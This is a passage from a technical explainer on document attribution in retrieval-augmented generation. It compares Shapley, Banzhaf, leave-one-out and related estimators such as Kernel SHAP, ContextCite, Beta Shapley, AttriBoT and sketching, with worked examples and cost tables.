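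The scores are hard to interpret. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values in statistics, asks what a value of 7.2 means. A log-likelihood utility gives a partial answer. Adding the document raises the log-probability by 7.2 on average across all orders in which the documents can be added, which corresponds to multiplying the probability by about 1,300. But this average may not match any change the developer could observe. In the Suvsambil example, adding document 1 raises the utility by either 38 or 3, which average to 20.5.

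Symmetry is also a choice. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes the rules that are possible if we drop symmetry but keep the other three axioms, along with a condition called monotonicity. These rules all average over orders of arrival, but may count some orders more than others. Suppose document 3 is a rewrite of document 1, and we count only the orders in which document 1 comes before document 3. Document 1 then gets 38 and document 3 gets 1. These scores still add up to 39, and many people would find them fairer to the original publisher than an almost equal split.

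Equal sharing can also mislead someone who uses the scores to decide what to delete. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, studied this problem in training data with clusters of interchangeable examples. When a cluster of $n$ examples is worth $u$ in total, each example has a Shapley value of $u/n$, so members of large clusters look the least valuable. Deleting the lowest-scoring examples first is harmless until the last member of a cluster is deleted, when accuracy drops sharply. The same could happen with documents. If three of them state one essential fact and a fourth states another, equally important one, each of the three gets a third of the fourth's score. A developer who keeps only documents with at least half of the top score would lose the first fact.

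Finally, symmetry and the null player axiom apply to measured utilities, not to what the documents say. Two identical documents count as interchangeable only if the model responds to them identically, and it may not when one comes earlier in the prompt. An irrelevant document will rarely score exactly zero, because almost any change to the prompt shifts the probabilities a little.

### How many evaluations exact scores need

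Leave-one-out needs $n + 1$ utilities, one for the full set and one for each removal. The exact Shapley value needs the utility of each of the $2^n$ subsets, so every additional document doubles the number of measurements. Ten documents can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, but these orders all draw on the same 1,024 subsets, so the developer can measure each subset's utility once and reuse it.

The times below assume half a second per evaluation, one after another:

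| Documents | Leave-one-out | Exact Shapley value | Time for leave-one-out | Time for exact Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 5.5 seconds | 8.5 minutes |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 10.5 seconds | 6 days |

Exact scores are practical for research with about ten documents, but rarely for a system that has to respond to users. Nematov and colleagues used 100 questions from each of two datasets, with ten documents per question, or 204,800 subsets for each model tested. Regenerating and grading answers takes more computation per subset, but Patel and colleagues had only six sources, and therefore 64 subsets, per question.

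The scores are exact only in the sense that the calculation includes every subset of the documents. If the utility is noisy, as a grader's rating can be, the scores are noisy too.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value also averages a document's marginal contributions, but it gives every subset of the other documents the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

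The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power, and *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proposed using it to value training data. It is the average amount that document $i$ adds to the utility when each of the other documents is independently included in the prompt with probability 1/2. Calculating it exactly requires the same $2^n$ utilities as the Shapley value.

In the Suvsambil example, document 1 has a Banzhaf value of (38 + 38 + 3 + 3)/4 = 20.5, the same as its Shapley value, and document 3 again gets 18.5. The two methods agree because only two documents matter. With more copies they move apart. Suppose that several documents are perfectly interchangeable and that any one of them raises the utility by the full 39. Using the formulas that Brajovic and colleagues derive for their clusters, the score of each document is:

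| Interchangeable documents | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 13 | 9.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.8 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.08 |

A copy adds something only when all the other copies are absent. With ten copies, a given copy comes before the other nine in one in ten random orders, but only one of the 512 equally weighted subsets of the other nine is empty. Heavy repetition therefore pushes Banzhaf values towards zero, much as it does leave-one-out scores.

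The ten Banzhaf values in the last row add up to less than 1, although the documents raised the utility by 39. The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, but not efficiency. The total matters a great deal for dividing a payment, but Zhang and colleagues note that it is often unimportant when only the ranking matters, and that one can rescale the values to add up to the right total.

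Equal weights do have an advantage when some utilities are unreliable. For example, $v(\varnothing)$ is unreliable if the model refuses to answer without documents. If there are ten documents and the refusal lowers $v(\varnothing)$ by 10, every document's Shapley value rises by 1, even if the document is irrelevant, but its Banzhaf value rises by only 0.02. Zhang and colleagues found a related difference when they added randomly labelled points to a training set. The original points lost more than 25% of their total Shapley value to the added points, while their Banzhaf values did not change.

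## Approximating the scores with fewer model calls

Computing exact Shapley values for ten documents takes 1,024 evaluations, one for each subset. An estimator evaluates far fewer subsets and approximates the scores from them. Two estimators may disagree because they evaluated too few subsets or because they are estimating different quantities. With plenty of samples, ContextCite approaches the Banzhaf value rather than the Shapley value, and Beta Shapley usually approaches neither. Other methods save calls without sampling. AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out scores, and MaxShapley uses a utility whose Shapley values are easy to compute.

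### Random orders: Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley

The Shapley value is an average over all orders in which the documents could arrive, so the obvious shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, used this approach to value training data and added a rule for stopping early. Applied to documents, their method, Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley (TMC-Shapley), works like this:

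1. Measure the utility of the empty set and of the full set.
2. Shuffle the documents into a random order of arrival.
3. Add them one at a time, measure the utility after each addition, and credit the change to the document just added.
4. Once the utility is within a chosen tolerance of v(D), stop and give the remaining documents zero for this order.
5. Repeat with new orders and average each document's credits.

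Without step 4, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the Shapley value. Stopping early saves calls but adds a small bias. In the example with two weather reports, v(D) is −1 and the value with document 1 alone is −2. With a tolerance of 1.5, every order that puts document 1 before document 3 stops before reaching document 3, so document 3 gets 0 instead of 1 in those orders. Even after all six orders, its score is 18 rather than 18.5.

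Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance from the noise in a model's measured performance on a finite test set. The log-probability of a fixed text has no such noise, so a developer needs another standard. A tolerance of 0.69, for instance, ignores any remaining change in the answer's probability of less than a factor of two. This carries some risk, because the utility may reach v(D) early even though one remaining document would lower it and another would raise it again, in which case both would get zero.

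Random orders can take many calls. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives a number of orders that is always enough for one score,

$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $r$ is the range of the document's marginal contributions, $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable error and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of a larger one. Document 1 contributes between 3 and 38, a range of 35. To get within 3.5 of its true score with 95% confidence, the formula asks for 185 orders. With ten documents, each order needs up to nine new evaluations, or 1,665 in all, which is more than the exact calculation takes.

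The formula overestimates how many orders are needed, and about half as many would be enough here. Different orders also share subsets, so a developer who stores the results never has to measure more than the 1,024 subsets of ten documents. That is thousands of times fewer than $10!$, although Nematov and colleagues write that TMC-Shapley and Beta Shapley need a number of utilities proportional to $n!$ for high accuracy.

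### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced for explaining predictions from input features, replaces the averaging with a regression. It fits a surrogate model that predicts the utility of a subset by adding up one number per document:

$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i.$$

The fit chooses the numbers that minimise the squared prediction errors, with each subset of size $s$ weighted by

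$$\pi(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}.$$

For ten documents the weights are:

| Documents in the subset | Number of such subsets | Weight of each | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 0.1 | 39% |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 0.0125 | 22% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 0.0036 | 17% |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 0.0018 | 15% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 7% |

The formula gives the empty set and the full set infinite weight, so the surrogate has to equal $v$ exactly on both. This fixes $\phi_0$ at $v(\varnothing)$ and makes the scores add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. Software can build these two conditions into the equations or, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes, replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million.

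Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting the surrogate to all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values, even if the surrogate predicts poorly. With three documents, the six subsets between the empty and the full set have the same weight, and the best fit in the weather example is 20.5, 0 and 18.5, the Shapley values found earlier. This surrogate predicts that document 1 alone raises the log-probability by 20.5, but the true figure is 38. It is off by 17.5 for four of the six subsets, including this one.

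Bad predictions matter once the developer measures only some of the subsets. If the utility were a sum over documents, almost any ten subsets would be enough to recover ten scores. When documents overlap, the scores depend on which subsets are sampled. A fit to documents 1 and 2 measured alone gives document 1 a score of 38, while a fit to documents 2 and 3 measured alone gives it 3.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes the sampled version, which draws subsets with probability proportional to their weight and then runs an ordinary regression under the constraint on the total. Because the sampling already favours the heavy subsets, weighting them again in the regression would make the scores converge to different values. About 39 of every 100 draws will be one of the 20 subsets with one or nine documents, and the developer can reuse the stored result whenever a subset repeats.

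#### Measuring subsets in pairs

Covert and Lee recommend measuring each sampled subset together with its complement, the documents it leaves out. In the weather example, document 1 alone adds 38 to the empty prompt, documents 2 and 3 together add 36, and all three add 39. Document 1 therefore scores 38 when added alone and 39 − 36 = 3 when added to the other two. The regression averages these scores to 20.5, which is document 1's exact Shapley value.

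Pairing works so well here because the two reports overlap only with each other. If documents interact only two at a time, the difference in utility between a subset and its complement is a sum over documents, which a linear surrogate can fit exactly. For ten such documents, nine well-chosen pairs plus the empty and full sets would give exact Shapley values with 20 evaluations. Each pair takes two evaluations, as *Adalina* (2026) points out in its analysis of paired sampling, so a fair comparison has to count both.

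Larger groups of overlapping documents need more samples. Suppose that three of ten documents state the same fact, that including one or more of them raises the log-probability by 39, and that the other seven have no effect. The Shapley values are 13 for each copy and 0 for the rest. If the developer measures only single documents and sets missing one document, the fit gives each copy 17.55 and each irrelevant document −1.95. The copies still rank first, but the irrelevant documents appear slightly harmful. Mid-sized subsets have little weight individually, but the fit needs them to capture how the three copies overlap.

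#### Bias and variance

Covert and Lee proved that sampled Kernel SHAP converges to the Shapley values, but could not prove that it is unbiased. They therefore ran it 250 times on a prediction from a census income dataset, and found that nearly all of the error was variance, meaning differences from one random sample to the next. They also derived a provably unbiased version, but they recommend the original because its variance was much lower. The original's variance appears to be inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error would take four times as many samples.

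The regression also makes fuller use of each measurement than random orders do, because every measured subset affects all the scores. In an early comparison on a decision tree with ten features, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that regression estimated the Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over sampled orders. That regression penalized large coefficients, but the 2017 theorem holds only without a penalty, so a developer who wants Shapley values should check that the software is not applying one.

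### ContextCite

ContextCite also fits a linear surrogate, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed it for prompts with dozens or hundreds of sentences. Its steps are:

1. Choose a number of ablations, $m$.
2. For each ablation, flip a fair coin for every source and keep those that come up heads.
3. Measure the probability of the target answer with the remaining sources, and convert it to log-odds, $y$.
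4. Fit a linear model to the results with LASSO, a regression method that sets many weights to zero.
5. Use the weights as the scores.

LASSO minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(y_k - b - \sum_i w_i z_{ki}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $z_{ki}$ is 1 if ablation $k$ kept source $i$ and 0 otherwise, $b$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A source gets a weight other than zero only if it improves the predictions enough to make up for the penalty.

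In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 ablations. An ordinary regression would have had 99 unknowns and 32 measurements, so infinitely many sets of scores would have fitted perfectly. LASSO's penalty favours solutions with few nonzero weights, which suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the Antarctica answer. Removing both changed the log-odds by about as much as the two separate removals added together, so a linear model predicted new ablations well. On a summarisation dataset and a question-answering dataset, LASSO also predicted unseen ablations more accurately than ordinary regression when there were few samples.

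With ten documents, sparsity is less important because there are only 11 unknowns, and 32 ablations are enough for an ordinary regression. The penalty still reduces noise, but it also shrinks real effects, so a document with a small influence may get a score of exactly zero.

### Why ContextCite does not converge to the Shapley value

Suppose we drop the penalty and keep adding samples. Every other document is equally common in the prompts with document $i$ and the prompts without it, so the effects of the other documents cancel out, and the weight of document $i$ approaches

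$$\big(\text{average utility with } i\big) - \big(\text{average utility without } i\big).$$

Each subset without document $i$ has an equally likely counterpart that adds only that document, so the difference between the two averages is the Banzhaf value. For document 1 in the weather example, the averages are −1.5 with the document and −22 without it, a difference of 20.5.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves this for a regression on all subsets and credits the result to Hammer and Holzman in 1992. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) derives it for items included at random with probability 1/2, as in ContextCite. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses the result to estimate Banzhaf values from a sample of subsets. Kernel SHAP gives the Shapley value instead because of its weights and its constraint on the total.

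With the penalty restored and unlimited samples, the LASSO formula above shrinks every Banzhaf value towards zero by $2\lambda$, and sets values smaller than $2\lambda$ in magnitude to zero. ContextCite's target is therefore a shrunken Banzhaf value of the log-odds. Nematov and colleagues used the log-likelihood as the utility for every method they tested, including ContextCite, so their version of ContextCite has a slightly different target from the original.

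The choice of which score to approximate can reverse a ranking. Suppose five documents repeat one fact worth 39 in total, and a sixth document adds 5 whatever else is in the prompt. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both give the sixth document 5, but Shapley gives each copy 7.8 and Banzhaf gives each copy 2.44, so the sixth document ranks last under Shapley and first under Banzhaf. In tests by Nematov and colleagues, ContextCite ranked documents much as exact Shapley values did, but this shows only that the two scores usually agreed on those documents.

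### Beta Shapley

Beta Shapley replaces the Shapley value's equal weights for each subset size with adjustable ones. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, first average a data point's marginal contributions over all subsets with $j-1$ other points, and call the result $\Delta_j$. The score is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \tilde{w}(j)\,\Delta_j, \qquad \tilde{w}(j) = n\binom{n-1}{j-1}\frac{B(j+\beta-1,\; n-j+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

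where $B$ is a standard function called the Beta function and the developer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If both are 1, every weight is 1 and the result is the Shapley value. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on small subsets. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on large ones, and the score approaches leave-one-out.

In the weather example, document 1 adds 38 when no other document is in the prompt, 20.5 on average when one other is, and 3 when both others are. The Shapley value weights each of these by a third, which gives document 1 a score of 20.5. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.667, 0.267 and 0.067, and the score is 31. Taking more samples won't remove this difference, because it comes from the weights.

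*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) treats Shapley, Beta Shapley and Banzhaf values as one family that differs only in how much weight each number of surrounding documents gets. The table shows part of those weights for ten documents, along with the scores for the two weather reports in the three-document example:

| Score | Weight on adding the document to an empty prompt (of ten) | Weight on adding it to the other nine | Document 1 | Document 3 |
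|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 100% | 3 | 1 |
| Beta Shapley, α = 1, β = 4 | 0.1% | 31% | 10 | 8 |
| Shapley | 10% | 10% | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Banzhaf | 0.2% | 0.2% | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Beta Shapley, α = 4, β = 1 | 31% | 0.1% | 31 | 29 |

Kwon and Zou favoured small subsets when valuing training data because one more example hardly changes a model that already has hundreds, so marginal contributions to large sets are mostly noise. Across 15 datasets, Beta Shapley with $\alpha = 16$ and $\beta = 1$ detected mislabelled examples with an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.458, compared with 0.411 for the Shapley value and 0.178 for leave-one-out. But when they removed points from the full training set, starting with the least valuable, the Shapley value did slightly better. Removing documents from a full prompt is closer to this second test, and ten documents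 are far fewer than the hundreds of examples that motivated the method.

To estimate the score, Kwon and Zou draw a subset size uniformly, draw a random subset of that size, measure one marginal contribution and multiply it by the weight for that size. Nematov and colleagues instead describe drawing the sizes from a Beta distribution. Done correctly, this estimates the same score, because sizes with more weight are drawn more often. However, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in Kwon and Zou's formula have the opposite roles to those in the standard Beta distribution. If a developer draws the share of documents to include from that distribution with $\alpha = 16$ and $\beta = 1$, most subsets will be large, although Kwon and Zou's setting is meant to favour small ones.

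In *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the slides for a workshop talk on the same study, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) conclude that TMC-Shapley and Beta Shapley need more samples. That is right for TMC-Shapley, apart from the small bias from stopping early. It is right for Beta Shapley only if both parameters were 1, and Nematov and colleagues don't give their values. Beta Shapley's match with exhaustive search improved little between 32 and 100 evaluations, as one would expect if it had a different target, although a noisy estimator could look the same. A fair test would compare the estimates with exact Beta Shapley values, which a developer can compute from the same 1,024 utilities. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* treats Shapley, Beta Shapley and weighted Banzhaf values as separate targets in its tests.

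### Letting earlier results choose the next subset

The methods so far choose subsets without looking at the results. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use each result to choose the next subset. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Their method, CAMAB, starts with a rough guess about each segment's weight and a measure of how uncertain that guess is. It then repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

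1. Draw a random weight for every segment, with a wider spread where the guess is less certain.
2. Build a prompt from the segments whose drawn weights are positive.
3. Measure the average log-probability per token of the target answer.
4. Update the guesses with Bayesian linear regression.

The final guesses are the scores. Segments that look useful keep appearing in the prompt, while doubtful ones still get an occasional chance.

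Pan and colleagues compared how well CAMAB, SHAP and ContextCite score individual sentences, using Llama-3.1-8B. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need several facts, removing the five sentences that CAMAB ranked highest with 40 model calls lowered the log-probability by 0.717, compared with 0.648 for SHAP and 0.632 for ContextCite. CAMAB's advantage over SHAP was largest with few calls. On a text-similarity measure where lower is better, CAMAB scored 0.525 and SHAP 0.668 for the top sentence after 20 calls, but after 60 calls they scored 0.511 and 0.527. On news summaries, CAMAB and SHAP were almost equal after 40 calls.

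CAMAB's scores are harder to interpret than those of the other methods. When a utility is not a simple sum over documents, the best linear fit depends on which subsets are used to fit it, and CAMAB increasingly picks subsets that make the answer likely. Its weights therefore estimate neither the Shapley nor the Banzhaf value. If both weather reports look useful early on, CAMAB may keep including them together, which provides little evidence about how to divide the credit between them.

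Pan and colleagues suggest that the precision matrix CAMAB tracks captures such interactions. But its update uses only which segments appeared together, not how likely the answer was, so at best it reflects interactions indirectly. They also warn that the method can settle on a poor solution in noisy cases, and that SHAP and ContextCite may give more plausible scores when many calls are possible. CAMAB makes most sense when prompts are long and the number of calls is very limited. With ten documents and 100 calls, a method with a known target is easier to check.

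### What 32, 64 and 100 evaluations buy

Nematov and colleagues tested budgets of 32, 64 and 100 utilities for ten documents. The table assumes half a second per evaluation, as before, and counts the empty and full sets as part of the budget:

| Evaluations | Share of all subsets | Time | Full random orders | Complementary pairs | Beta Shapley samples per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3% | 16 seconds | 3.3 | 15 | 1.6 |
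| 64 | 6% | 32 seconds | 6.9 | 31 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 50 seconds | 10.9 | 49 | 5 |

Three random orders are too few to estimate the scores well. Suppose the two weather reports are in a prompt with eight irrelevant documents. In each order, whichever report comes first gets nearly all the credit. With three orders, there is a one-in-four chance that the same report comes first every time, so that it scores at least 36 and the other at most 3. The typical error in document 1's score is about 10 points at 32 evaluations and about 5 at 100. TMC-Shapley would do somewhat better, because stopping early leaves evaluations for more orders. An ordinary linear fit to uniformly sampled subsets has a typical error of roughly 4 points at 32 evaluations and 2 at 100. Kernel SHAP with complementary pairs could be exact at 32, because only two documents overlap.

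For ten documents, 32 evaluations with a regression method may be enough to find one or two dominant documents. Using 64 or 100 is safer when the developer needs to rank documents with similar scores or when several documents repeat the same fact. Kernel SHAP with paired samples is a sensible default for Shapley values. For Banzhaf values, the developer can fit an ordinary regression to uniform samples. When scoring a hundred sentences instead of ten documents, 100 evaluations are too few for an ordinary regression, and ContextCite's penalty becomes necessary.

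The simplest test of stability is to run the estimator again with new random subsets. Suppose five runs of 100 evaluations give these invented scores:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 6.1 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Document B | 5.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Document C | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Documents A and B clearly matter more than document C, but B scores higher than A in two of the five runs, so the order of A and B is uncertain. The developer can report them as tied or pool all the measurements and fit once more. The runs must draw their subsets independently, because reusing the same random seed would give the same scores and make them look more stable than they are. If a subset comes up twice, the developer can reuse its stored utility.

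Five runs of 100 measurements take about half as much computation as the exact calculation, which is too much for every question. A developer can run the test on a few dozen typical questions to choose a number of measurements, then use that number for the rest. Another check, which needs no further model calls, is to split the measurements from one run into random halves, fit each half separately and compare the scores. This check understates the method's stability because each fit uses only half the data.

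Stable scores can still be wrong for the purpose. Leave-one-out gives the same result every time if the utility has no noise, and Beta Shapley with unequal parameters can converge to 31 for a document whose Shapley value is 20.5. The developer can check the scores for a few questions against all 1,024 subsets of ten documents, but checking every subset is impossible with 50. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* instead uses a separate estimate from 200,000 evaluations as its reference. That many evaluations are feasible for small models that run in a fraction of a millisecond, but at half a second each they would take more than a day for a single question.

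## Lowering the cost for long contexts and fast systems

At half a second per evaluation, even 32 evaluations take 16 seconds, which is far too slow for a search engine. Long contexts make the problem worse, because doubling the number of sentences in a prompt doubles the number of leave-one-out evaluations and makes each one take about twice as long, so the total work roughly quadruples.

AttriBoT reduces the compute needed for leave-one-out evaluations, and a sketching algorithm from November 2026 reduces the number of these evaluations needed for a very long prompt. MaxShapley avoids ablation by using a different utility, which also changes what the scores mean.

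### Cheaper leave-one-out scores with AttriBoT

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines four shortcuts, the first of which is to reuse computation. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes numbers for each token, called keys and values, that attention uses when the model processes later tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it. If a developer removes the seventh of ten documents, the keys and values for the first six stay the same, so the model can load them from a cache and reprocess only the last three documents.

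Without the cache, removing each of ten documents in turn means reading 10 × 9 = 90 documents. With it, the model reads only the documents that follow the removed one, which is nine for the first removal, eight for the second and so on, or 45 in all. This halves the reading and leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding errors. The measured speedup was about 1.6 times.

The same cache would save even more computation on exact Shapley values, as long as the documents stay in their original order. The 1,024 subsets of ten documents contain 5,120 documents in total, but every non-empty subset is a smaller subset plus one final document. A program that goes through the subsets in a suitable order therefore processes only 1,023 documents, plus the question and answer for each subset.

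The second shortcut is to score paragraphs before sentences. The developer scores each paragraph by removing it, keeps the few highest-scoring paragraphs, and then removes single sentences from what remains. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the two had a correlation of 0.97. The assumption fails when two paragraphs state the same fact. Removing either one changes little, so the first stage may discard both.

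The third method is to let a smaller model do the scoring. The large model writes the answer, and a small proxy model from the same family computes how likely that answer is with and without each source. Using an 8-billion-parameter proxy for a 70-billion-parameter model reduces the scoring computation by a factor of 70/8 = 8.75. The proxy's probabilities have to change in much the same way as the large model's when sources are removed, but the proxy doesn't have to be able to write the answer itself. On HotpotQA, the sentence scores from Llama 8B had a correlation of 0.94 with those from Llama 70B, and even a one-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Proxies from another family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, did somewhat worse.

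Finally, a proxy can prune the context before the large model scores what is left. This takes more computation than using the proxy alone, but the final scores come from the model that wrote the answer. The ten sources that Llama 8B scored highest included 85% of the sources that stood out in Llama 70B's scores.

The formulas that Liu and colleagues derive give the following savings for a context of 50 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, with a 70B model and an 8B proxy:

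| Method | Work, in sentences read by the 70B model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Plain leave-one-out | 2,450 | 1 |
| Cache | 1,225 | 2 |
| Paragraphs first, keeping two of ten | 540 | 4.5 |
| Proxy only | 280 | 8.75 |
| Proxy, then the 70B model on the top ten sentences | 370 | 6.6 |

The savings from a 1B proxy, the cache and the paragraph stage multiply to a theoretical factor of about 635. Real savings are smaller, partly because the formulas ignore the time the model takes to process the question and the answer.

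#### How well the shortcuts preserve the scores

Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on about 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia articles) and QASPER (questions about research papers). The sources were single sentences in HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 and paragraphs in QASPER, with about 40 to 50 sources per question. They used AttriBoT to explain answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

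For every question, they first computed exact leave-one-out scores with the large model, then used a statistical test to find outliers, the sources with unusually high scores. They used mean average precision to measure how well each approximate method ranked these outliers at the top. For each outlier, this measure takes the share of outliers among all sources ranked at or above it, then averages these shares, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If a question has two outliers and a method ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the score is 0.75.

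By this measure, AttriBoT was more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and still matched its outliers better than earlier methods did. At that speed, scoring all the sources took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer. The main exception was Qwen 72B, where plain attention weights unexpectedly beat AttriBoT at some levels of compute. HotpotQA also has human labels for the important sentences, and a 300-fold speedup reduced mean average precision on those labels by only 10%.

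The comparison with ContextCite is less informative than it looks, because some of ContextCite's apparent error may come from estimating a different quantity. Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to approximate leave-one-out scores, but with many samples its weights approach shrunken Banzhaf values.

A method that agrees with leave-one-out also overlooks the influence of repeated passages, so Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates first. They also advise always using the cache, and keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences when only a small part of the context is relevant.

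Leave-one-out takes only 11 evaluations for ten whole documents, so a developer may need only the cache and a proxy. A proxy also needs only the text of the answer, so it could score answers from a closed model. But with a closed model, the developer has no exact scores to check the proxy against, and may not have a small model from the same family.

### An earlier route: TextGenSHAP

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) had already used some similar ideas to compute Shapley values faster. The method generates a new answer for each sampled subset and tracks how the probabilities of the different answers change. It spends most of its time generating those answers one token at a time.

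The method saves time by storing answers in a tree. Ablated prompts often lead to the same few answers, so the model can check in a single pass whether the tree already contains the answer it would give, and it generates an answer token by token only if the tree doesn't. This is a form of speculative decoding, in which a model checks guessed text instead of generating it from scratch. The method also scores whole documents first, then moves on to sentences and then words only where the score passes a threshold.

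With ten documents and 100 random orders, the standard method took 20.3 hours to score single tokens with the T5-XXL model. Working from documents down to words with a threshold of 30% reduced this to about two hours, and the tree of answers reduced it to 1.1 hours. Part of the speedup comes from estimating Owen-Winter values, which divide each document's credit among its own sentences and words, instead of ordinary Shapley values, which treat all the tokens as separate players.

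Scoring whole documents was much faster, with the time on a model called T5-FiD falling from 5.25 minutes to 8.5 seconds. T5-FiD encodes each document separately, so Enouen and colleagues could encode the documents once and reuse the results for every subset. Models such as Llama process the prompt from start to finish, so the keys and values of the third document depend on the first two. A developer can reuse them only if everything before that document stays the same.

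### Estimating every leave-one-out score from a few sketches

AttriBoT reduces the computation needed for the evaluations, but it still removes sources one by one. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the leave-one-out scores together. Under one assumption about the model, the number of evaluations they need depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of sources.

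#### From removal to a dial

They first replace removal with an adjustable setting for each source, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). Values in between reduce the model's attention to the source. To do this, they multiply the source's weight in every attention calculation by one minus the setting. The utility is then a smooth function of all the settings, so they can use calculus to describe how it changes.

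Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, gives the slope for every dial at once, at a small multiple of the cost of one evaluation. But a slope describes only a small turn of the dial. Take the two weather reports about Suvsambil again. With both in the prompt the utility is −1, without document 1 it is −4, without document 3 it is −2, and without either it is −40. One smooth function that matches these four values is

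$$f(w_1, w_3) = -1 - 0.5w_1 - 0.1w_3 - 2.5w_1^2 - 0.9w_3^2 - 35w_1w_3,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_3$ are the dials for documents 1 and 3. The slope for document 1 is −0.5, which suggests that removing it would lower the utility by 0.5. The true drop is 3, and the other 2.5 comes from the squared term.

An accurate estimate therefore needs higher-order terms, but there are too many to compute one by one. 100 sources give 10,000 second-order coefficients and a million third-order ones. Leave-one-out needs only the coefficients that involve a single source, such as the −2.5 and −0.9 above, because it moves only one dial at a time.

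#### Using random directions

The algorithm estimates these coefficients by moving all the dials at once in a random direction and measuring how each source's slope changes. Half of that change, multiplied by the source's own part of the direction, is an estimate of its second-order coefficient. For the two weather reports, with directions made up of +1 and −1, the estimates are:

| Direction for documents 1 and 3 | Estimate for document 1 | Estimate for document 3 |
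|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | −20 | −18.4 |
| +1, −1 | 15 | 16.6 |
| Average | −2.5 | −0.9 |

The averages are exact because the interaction between the two documents cancels out, but each single estimate is far off because that interaction is much larger than the effects being estimated. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of +1 and −1 because random signs don't isolate the right coefficients beyond the second order.

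They call the result of one random direction a sketch. To combine the sketches, they drop the most extreme estimates and average the rest. They also estimate how noisy each source's score is. For the noisiest scores, they remove the source and measure the effect directly. In this example, both weather reports would be strong candidates for this.

#### The stability assumption

The method works well only if the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, introduced this condition, called stability, to predict how a model would behave if certain examples had been left out of its training data. Let the size of the terms of order $r$ be the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients. Stability requires that for every positive number $B$, this size is at most

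$$\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r},$$

where $\alpha(B)$ does not depend on $r$. The main theorem uses $B = 4$. The second-order terms can then have a size of at most $\alpha(4)/16$, the third-order terms at most $\alpha(4)/64$, and so on. The algorithm can ignore everything beyond the first few orders because the rest adds up to very little.

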